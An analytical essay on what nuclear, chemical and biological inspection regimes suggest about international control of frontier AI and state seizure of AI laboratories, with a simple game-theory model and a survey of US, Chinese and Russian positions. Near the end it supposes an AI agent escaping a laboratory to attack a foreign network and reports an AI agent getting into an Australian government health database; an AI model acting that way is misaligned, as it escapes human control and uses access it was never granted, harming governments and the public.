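Iraq was an NPT member with a safeguards agreement, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They saw the buildings that Iraq had declared and had little right to look for anything it had not. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings nearby and at sites the inspectors had never heard of.

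Inspectors learned the truth about Iraq's nuclear programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. An oil embargo would stay in place until it did. Inspectors could now go anywhere and seize documents. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to keep a team away from trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September, another team found papers describing the bomb programme and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi forces surrounded it in a Baghdad car park for four days.

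Even with those powers, the work was slow. Iraq admitted making biological agents only in July 1995, after inspectors had shown that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. The next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted putting the agents into weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the press soon revealed that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders. Any government deciding whether to let inspectors into an AI laboratory would worry about similar spying.

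In November 2002 the Council unanimously sent the inspectors back to Iraq. By March 2003 they had found no weapons stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States and Britain did not believe that Iraq had disarmed, and invaded. The American-led survey that followed found no significant stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The inspections of the 1990s had therefore worked much better than most governments realised at the time, although Iraq was then a defeated country under embargo.

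The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. A state that accepts the protocol must report more of its nuclear-related activities and let inspectors into more places, including some with no declared nuclear material. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The agency was confident that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For 61 others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. That does not mean it suspected them of cheating, but it is a modest result given that inspectors have had decades of practice and that nuclear material gives off radiation they can detect.

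### North Korea leaves the treaty

In 1992, North Korea told IAEA inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's samples soon suggested that it had done so several times, and perhaps made much more. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

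The IAEA's board reported the matter to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty, partly because China opposed sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 the United States offered it fuel oil and two power reactors if it froze its plutonium plants. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its final withdrawal in January 2003.

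The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows any member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after the country tested its first bomb in October 2006, with China and Russia voting in favour. The Council tightened the sanctions several times over the next eleven years, during which North Korea tested five more bombs.

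The inspectors did their job in North Korea, but other governments could not agree on how to respond to what they found until the country had a weapon that made it dangerous to confront. Enforcement has since weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the UN experts who monitored the sanctions. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea, if asked, among the agency's aims.

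An AI treaty would also need an exit clause, since few governments would join without one. But a three-month notice period would be useless against a government that had seized a frontier model, because it could make full use of the model during those months.

### Iran and the missing uranium

The inspection system had its best negotiated result in Iran, followed by one of its worst failures. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 over undeclared nuclear work. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it did not. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to ship out almost all its enriched uranium and accept unusually close monitoring, and the Council suspended the sanctions. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal when President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits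 a year later and cut back the monitoring in 2021.

The Iran nuclear deal was designed so that no permanent member could veto the return of UN sanctions. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto a resolution to do so. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that a resolution to continue the relief won only four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September. But Russia and China say that the snapback was illegal. The Secretary-General proposed experts to monitor the sanctions, and the Council never approved them. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the two countries vetoed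 an extension of the experts' mandate on 17 September 2026, despite eleven votes in favour. The sanctions are therefore in force without UN experts to monitor compliance.

By then the inspectors had also lost track of the uranium. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

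The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of Iran's undamaged nuclear sites in autumn 2025. They stopped all visits when war broke out again in February 2026, and resumed around the start of June with a routine inspection of the Bushehr power station. They have not regained access to the sites bombed in 2025. Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA (2026) has not been able to verify any of it since.

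The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the referral and declared that it had no legal basis. Both had supported the first sanctions on Iran in 2006.

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible" and that treaty law excuses a state from duties that an attack has made impossible to perform (Najafi, 2026). He also pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons and had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. The safety argument has some force during a war, but it does not explain why Iran has failed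 to send the agency an updated account of its uranium, which would not require anyone to enter a damaged building. The absence of proven diversion is also weak evidence of compliance when nobody can check the material.

At the latest board meeting, on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, as saying that no technical reason now prevents access (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Inspectors had visited only one site, Bushehr, in the previous quarter. Iran has said it will accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, but *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 13 November that members of its parliament were discussing whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

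The strikes may have damaged inspection well beyond Iran. Israel and the United States bombed plants that IAEA staff had been visiting for years, and a government that opens a sensitive site to inspectors must now consider whether their reports will help someone target it. It is also far from clear that bombing worked better than inspecting. Reuters' *IAEA finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war* (2026) reports that the IAEA made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's nuclear programme after three months of war in 2026, though without access it had little new evidence.

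### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires all 193 members, including the permanent members of the Security Council, to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have. Governments declared just over 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stayed at the destruction plants while they were operating. Russia destroyed the last of its 40,000 tonnes in 2017. The United States finished in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years after the final deadline. Chemical weapons are the only class of weapons of mass destruction whose declared stocks governments have completely destroyed under international inspection.

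The great powers gave up chemical weapons partly because they no longer needed them. Troops with masks and protective suits can keep fighting through a gas attack, and both the United States and Russia had nuclear weapons to deter one. Their old shells and rockets were also leaking and expensive to guard.

The OPCW also routinely inspects about 200 industrial sites a year, because many ingredients of nerve and mustard agents have ordinary uses. If one member suspects another, it can demand a challenge inspection of any place in that country. The accused government has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member council can stop the visit. But it can keep the team out of the site for up to 108 hours after the team lands, and may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation.

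Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is, on paper, the strongest inspection power in any global arms treaty, but no state has ever used it. Governments fear embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and a retaliatory demand to inspect one of their own sites. The US Congress weakened the power in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Britain did not request a challenge inspection even after it accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a Soviet-designed nerve agent in 2018. The OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile only months before the poisoning.

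### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's main ally, then negotiated a deal with the Americans. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and on 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which ordered it to give up its chemical weapons. By June 2014 the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country, in the middle of a civil war. The United States destroyed the most dangerous of them on a ship in the Mediterranean.

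Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme, and its forces went on using chlorine, which it was allowed to keep for civilian purposes, and later sarin. In Resolution 2118, the Security Council had promised measures under Chapter VII if Syria disobeyed, but imposing them required another vote. In 2015 the Council created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify the attackers. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent. In October 2017 they also held the government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia disputed their methods and vetoed the renewal of their mandate three times in less than four weeks, and the investigation ended that November.

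The OPCW's members partly got round the veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step made Bashar al-Assad's government give up what it had hidden. Inspectors got real cooperation only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW then said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme.

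Inspectors removed a large chemical arsenal from Syria in nine months, then spent a decade trying and failing to find the rest. Their progress stalled because Russia and the United States no longer wanted the same thing. In 2013 Russia wanted to prevent an American attack on its ally, and the deal to remove the weapons achieved that. Once the threat had passed, Russia had little reason to help investigators who were building a case against Assad.

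### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but has no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then secretly expanded its own germ weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

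A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Only Russia has done this. In 2022 it accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and its proposal for an inquiry received two votes, its own and China's.

States spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. They had a point about cheats, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a government can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a vial after they leave. But visits might still have made a programme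 the size of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat much harder to hide.

Biology is probably the closest of the three to AI, where civilian and military uses overlap in the same way. A government can also delete a model's weights before inspectors visit and restore them from a copy afterward.

### What the treaties did achieve

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and the IAEA then spent about two years checking the country's uranium stocks against old production records before accepting that none was missing. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

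Chesterman attributes the small number of nuclear states partly to governments' own decisions and partly to the inspection regime that verifies them. Many countries had other reasons not to build the bomb. Japan and West Germany relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their nuclear plans. But a government is more likely to do without the bomb if it can be fairly sure that its neighbour is doing the same. Inspectors provide that assurance, and have been most useful to governments that did not intend to cheat.

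The Montreal Protocol of 1987, an environmental treaty, has done better than any of the weapons treaties. It phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every UN member has joined. Companies soon had affordable substitutes for most uses, a fund helped poorer countries to switch, and members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Cheating could also be detected from a distance by measuring the air, a method that would not reveal an unauthorised copy of an AI model. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell within about a year.

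### Scoring AI

Four conditions recur in the successes. The cases are few and the conditions often occurred together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

| Condition | Present | Absent | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low military value | Chemical weapons after the Cold War | North Korea's bomb | Poor |
| Visible facilities | Declared reactors and enrichment plants | Soviet germ laboratories | Good for data centres, poor for weights |
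| Agreement among the great powers | Iraq in 1991, Syria in 2013 | Syria in 2017, Iran in 2026 | Poor |
| Cheap substitutes | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Fair for customers, poor for governments seeking a lead |

AI scores worst on military value. The US Defense Department fought Anthropic for months over the right to use its model without restrictions, which is harder than most generals fought to keep mustard gas. An army can also use a frontier model every day for intelligence, planning and attack, whereas nerve agents mostly stay in storage. The score could improve for a narrow category of uses, such as designing plagues. Governments might well agree that nobody gains from those, and a treaty against them would require governments to give up much less than a treaty against seizure.

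A large data centre is at least as easy to find as an enrichment plant, since it needs a great deal of electricity and deliveries of thousands of chips. An inspector could confirm that it exists and perhaps estimate how much computing it does. To detect a seizure, the inspector would also need to know which model is running there and on whose orders, which would be much harder to find out.

The great powers' record of agreement in 2026 is discouraging. The United States and Russia both spoke against international control of AI at the UN in September, and the Security Council's permanent members can no longer agree even on who should monitor sanctions against Iran. Agreement would not be enough either, since they voted together against North Korea for over a decade and it kept its nuclear weapons. But without agreement, nobody enforced what inspectors found in Syria and Iran.

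A hospital that loses access to a seized frontier model can often switch to an openly published one and put up with somewhat worse results. Such substitutes limit the harm a seizure does abroad, which makes other governments less likely to fight over it. They do not discourage a government that wants its model to be better than everyone else's, because a model available to everyone cannot give it that advantage.

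Inspectors would do best if a small, isolated state seized a foreign company's data centre. They would know the site, and the great powers might unite against the government as they did against Iraq in 1991. Inspectors could then seal the building and count the chips. But Iraq hid its biological weapons for four years after losing a war and while under embargo. A government could also hide model weights, which fit on a few drives that one person can carry out in a bag.

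## Why do states bypass international bodies when they value a technology?

States tend to use international bodies when they have to give up little to cooperate, and to go around them when a technology might determine which state is strongest. The United States, China and Russia all treat AI as that kind of technology. The United States rejects international control outright, China supports a role for the UN while tightening its own controls, and Russia wants each state to decide for itself. In 2026, the United States and China agreed on a direct channel between themselves, which either can stop using at any time.

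### Four explanations

In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that international bodies mostly reflect the distribution of power among states. The strongest states create these bodies and use them only when it suits them. He also thought that cooperation is hard even when nobody cheats, because a government has to worry that a rival is gaining more from the deal. That worry is reasonable in AI, where a rival could use this year's gains to build a better model next year.

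Much of the UN's record fits this view. British and French troops left Suez once the United States withheld money, while Soviet troops stayed in Hungary. But powerful states also work hard to stop bodies that supposedly make no difference. Russia used its veto to end the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, and the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Governments seem to think that published evidence can hurt them even when no penalty follows.

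Robert Keohane had offered a more hopeful theory in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that states are selfish, but pointed out that making and checking agreements is expensive. A permanent body gives governments a place to bargain, common rules and information about who is following them. Nearly two hundred countries could not all inspect one another's reactors, but they can jointly fund one inspectorate. Keohane developed the theory mainly from trade, money and oil, where a victim of cheating normally has time to recover and retaliate, so it is less reassuring if one successful act of cheating could settle the contest.

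Optimists also point out that states obey most of their treaties, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this may be because the treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. Nearly every driver would likewise obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour. A stricter treaty creates more temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger punishment. Even the destruction of chemical weapons partly fits this argument, since Congress ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of the American stockpile, twelve years before the treaty came into force. But nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a determined sceptic can dismiss any success as shallow. The argument clearly applies to the UN's AI resolutions, though, because a government could nationalise a developer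 and still comply with all of them.

James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two governments may fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. If one of them expects to become much stronger, it can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody could hold it to that promise. The other government knows this and may act while it still can. The Baruch Plan had a similar problem because it asked Stalin to trust an American promise to disarm later. An AI developer close to a decisive advance would create the same problem for every government that did not control it.

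### An illustration with numbers

A simple repeated game shows how these arguments fit together. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of how any real government would behave.

Suppose two states have agreed to limit their development of frontier AI. Each state gets R in every round in which both keep the agreement. A state that breaks it by seizing a developer and racing ahead gets T in that round. With probability q, the breach brings that state lasting dominance, worth W in every later round. Otherwise the rival retaliates permanently, and the state that broke the agreement gets only P in each later round. The discount factor d measures patience. If d is 0.9, a gain in the next round is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now.

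Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as breaking it if:

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + d[(1 − q)P + qW]/(1 − d)

If R is 3, T and W are both 5, P is 1 and d is 0.9, restraint is worth 3/0.1, or 30. Cheating is worth 5 + 9[(1 − q) + 5q], which simplifies to 14 + 36q, where q is the chance of dominance. If q is zero, cheating is worth 14, less than half as much as restraint, and the agreement holds easily. Keohane had roughly this situation in mind. But cheating becomes the better choice once q exceeds 16/36, or about 44 per cent.

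Patience helps less than one might expect. In most repeated games, states that care enough about the future will cooperate. Here, even if d rises almost to 1, the threshold rises only to 50 per cent, because a patient state also values the many future rounds in which it would be dominant. Other changes matter more:

| Change, with everything else as before | Restraint fails once q exceeds |
| --- | --- |
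| None | 44% |
| Dominance is worth twice as much (W = 10) | 20% |
| The rival takes three rounds to notice the breach | 31% |
| Punishment leaves the cheat with nothing (P = 0) | 56% |
| Restraint pays better (R = 4) | 72% |
| Dominance is worth no more than restraint (W = 3) | 89% |

In this example, sharing the benefits of restraint more generously does more to discourage a government from breaking the agreement than a harsher punishment does. The last row might describe a government that expected the winner of the race to lose control of its own AI. That government would have little reason to break the agreement even if it was likely to win.

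The probability q depends mainly on how long a lead lasts. If a seized model falls behind within a few months, as jhallard expects, a seizure brings no lasting dominance and q is low. If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, a lead of a few months might keep growing, and q would be much higher. The probability falls when rivals can copy a model quickly, by stealing its weights or training on its answers, and have enough compute to catch up. It may also differ between the two states. Because the United States has far more computing power than China, Washington might still be tempted to break an agreement that Beijing could safely keep. A government also acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. Officials who have heard for years that AI will decide the next war might seize a developer that could never have given them dominance.

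The calculation's biggest omission is fear, because it assumes that a state which keeps the agreement can count on its rival to do the same. If each round instead carries a 5 per cent risk that the rival breaks out first and leaves the state with nothing, restraint is worth only about 21 and fails once q exceeds about 19 per cent. Two governments that would both prefer to keep the agreement could then break it because each fears the other will do so first.

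The game also includes only two countries and treats each government as a single person, although a defence ministry and a treasury may want different things. It assumes that the victim will keep punishing forever, even though this also hurts the victim. It also starts after the states have agreed on terms. Fearon argued in a later paper, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), that governments which care a lot about the future may bargain harder because they will have to live with the terms for a long time. The country ahead in AI would want terms that freeze its lead, while the country behind would want to catch up before agreeing.

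### The American case against UN control

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he said much the same at a summit in New Delhi the following February. At the Council's September 2026 meeting, he said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development, according to Shang and Tan. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought the administration was by then nearly alone in wanting AI to accelerate without government rules.

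Reports differ on how much regulation Trump himself opposes. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed careful management. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says he opposed "globalist" regulation. The second version would leave room for strict American rules, and it fits his attack on a "globalist scheme" at the UN two months earlier.

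Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, makes the fullest argument in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He objects to UN plans to help every country obtain a minimum of its own computers, data and models, partly through a proposed multibillion-dollar fund. He imagines forty governments each paying for a national champion in a market too small to support one, and all of them copying last year's technology. He would rather they follow the American approach to 5G mobile networks. The United States had no large maker of the core equipment, so its companies bought it from allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over it.

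This is good economic advice as long as the supplier keeps supplying. Helberg presented the same idea at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models was then 13 days old and still in force. A minister who wanted a domestic model, even a worse one, could reasonably have answered that it would still be running.

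Helberg's essay also supports jhallard's case against nationalisation. He writes that a country gains nothing by hoarding a model "that will be obsolete within the year", and that the ability of its companies and institutions to keep learning is what counts.

The administration also objects to the UN itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that international bodies favour "burdensome regulations" and are increasingly open to influence from the Chinese Communist Party, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology. Officials could make a stronger case against a UN regime than they usually do. Diplomats need years to agree on a text, while a frontier model is out of date in months. In bodies where each state has one vote, a coalition of governments that censor their citizens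 could write rules that suit them. Nobody yet knows how to check that a country has no hidden copy of a model. An unverifiable treaty would restrict the United States more than China, because American companies have to deal with journalists, courts and employees who may disclose what they know.

The last of these objections is the hardest to answer. It applies to limits on what states may build or own, but much less to incident reporting, because a government gains little by hiding an accident. The fear of capture is a weaker objection because the United States can veto any Security Council decision and refuse to join any treaty. Hostile rules could therefore reach its companies mainly through other countries' laws. Slowness is also a problem, but the United States has contributed to it, most recently at the November weapons talks.

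American officials also make it harder for rivals to accept restraint. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a commentary that praised the 2025 speech, interpreted the speech to mean that the United States would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". A Chinese official who took this literally would conclude that Washington sought the lasting dominance that makes the game above break down.

### China's support for the UN

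China presents itself as the UN's defender. At the Security Council's September 2026 meeting, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). At home, though, Beijing has kept control of decisions about AI. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that Chinese authorities released a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework nine days before the meeting, with an updated list of risks and measures against them. The commerce ministry's draft export controls came three weeks after the meeting.

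Beijing can argue that these positions are consistent. Every government that exports sensitive technology restricts some of those exports, and the Chinese draft leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models over the internet. The UN is also the only forum where countries without a frontier developer can take part. Rules made by the G7 or an American-led club would affect these countries without giving them a say.

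Many of those countries agree that they need a say. According to the United Nations transcript of the 2025 debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework because a few countries and companies held so much power over everyone else. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of global capacity to store and process data. These governments have the most to gain from an international body but are the least able to create one without the great powers.

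China has given up little so far by supporting a strong UN role. It knows that the United States will oppose one, and rules that slowed the United States would help China, which is in second place. Letting foreign inspectors into DeepSeek or Alibaba would be a better test of China's support, but Beijing is not known to have offered that. Zhang reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the September meeting, but none of the four speakers listed by Shang and Tan was from a Chinese company. The reason is unclear and may have been only a scheduling problem.

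### Russia's insistence on national decisions

Russia's deputy ambassador, named in Xinhua's Chinese text as Aleksandr Lepkin, told the same meeting that reducing the risks of AI means first of all keeping humans in control of it. He said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that international discussion should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

There is a reasonable argument for this. Governments answer for what their armed forces do, and they know their own systems better than a foreign official could. Requiring consensus protects weaker states from rules that leading countries write to keep their lead, and a discussion between governments would stop American companies from helping to write the rules. Russia has no developer to match OpenAI or DeepSeek, so it has more reason than most to fear an agreement that preserved the current ranking.

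Consensus lets a single government block all the others, as Russia did at the November weapons talks. Letting each government decide on its own controls would not protect against seizure either, because the government setting the controls would be the one taking the system. At most, Russia could not consistently complain if Washington took over an American laboratory.

### The incident channel

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to deal with each other directly, and their narrow deal has moved faster than either the UN's new processes or the work of groups of like-minded states. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as moving on all three levels at once.

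The AI dialogue between China and the United States grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry placed the first dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other of threats. Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

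The United States and China did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for "SI incidents", short for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents". Neither government defined an incident in the sentences quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the leaders met.

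The next talks were due by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought both governments might prefer to begin with farm trade, which is much easier than AI or chips.

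Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first wording would affect missile defences that fire automatically because a human may be too slow. The second would require little, since neither president is likely to want a machine to start a war without his approval. Downs and his colleagues would expect states to keep a promise limited to major actions but would not be impressed by their compliance. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024.

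Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. The two governments were willing to warn each other of accidents, but they kept competing for the computing power that would determine who was ahead.

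The channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese network, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the United States hadn't intended the attack. A government that seized a laboratory because a model had become dangerous could also use the channel to assure its rival that it wasn't preparing to use the model in a war. But nothing obliges either government to call or tell the truth, and the other may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

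Placing the dialogue under the trade talks gives officials a reason to keep meeting, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Other countries have no access to the US-China channel, so it would not have warned Australia that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion on the day of the September Council meeting, the Center on International Cooperation reports.

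### Pax Silica

The United States has also built its own group, Pax Silica. It launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain, to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and computing power for AI. Helberg, who designed it, describes a coalition in which one country contributes compute, another minerals, and others talent or capital. At the second summit, in June 2026, he announced a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which calls on governments to treat AI as a source of growth before considering restrictions. The deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, said more than 20 countries supported the initiative and dismissed global governance at the UN as a "myth", according to Prokerala.

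States have long used small groups of suppliers to control access to technology. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used an informal committee in Paris, known as CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Such a group can act quickly because its members already agree on most things and control what others need. Keohane would recognise that a regular forum makes cooperation easier, and Mearsheimer would point out that its most powerful members run it.

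Pax Silica might discourage some seizures better than the UN could. A Pax Silica member that occupied an American company's data centre would risk losing chips, investment and its partners' trust, and the United States could impose that penalty without winning nine votes in the Security Council. The arrangement mainly protects American companies, though. If Washington seized a model its partners relied on, they could complain, but few could withhold anything without hurting themselves more than the United States. Even the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, would find it hard to use them as leverage against the country that guarantees its defence.

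### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect force to restrain rival states' AI projects where treaties cannot. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. The three argue that this is already roughly the situation, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. They say governments should make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

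In the game, a credible threat of sabotage lowers q, because rivals can stop a breach before it brings dominance. Such a threat doesn't require a treaty, inspectors or a Security Council vote. It would also give a government a reason not to nationalise its AI industry openly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project would alarm China and invite the attacks they describe.

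Critics doubt that the threat would work. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals may not be able to see how close a project is to success, so they could attack a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under the sabotage plan a state would have to strike first, based on an intelligence report, against a country that might have nuclear weapons.

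Defenders can answer that the threat need not be certain to succeed. A government might well slow down if it saw a fair chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars. This is plausible for large training runs, but less so for a model that already exists, because its owner can keep copies in places the attackers don't know about. A rival would therefore have to act before the model was finished, when the evidence of danger was weakest. The United States also has far more data centres to defend than China does.

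Bombing a data centre on suspicion would almost certainly be illegal, but Israel's strikes on Iran in 2025 suggest that the law might not prevent it. A government that feared such a strike would have good reason to quietly take control of its AI developers and spread their model weights across hidden sites.

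## Could a new institution bind the state that holds the system?

No proposed institution could stop the United States or China from taking over a laboratory on its own territory. A few could alert other governments to a takeover within days. Dividing control of a model or its chips among several countries could leave a government with less worth seizing. Most of the proposals address other dangers, such as a secret training run or a badly tested model, and their rules often don't cover seizure.

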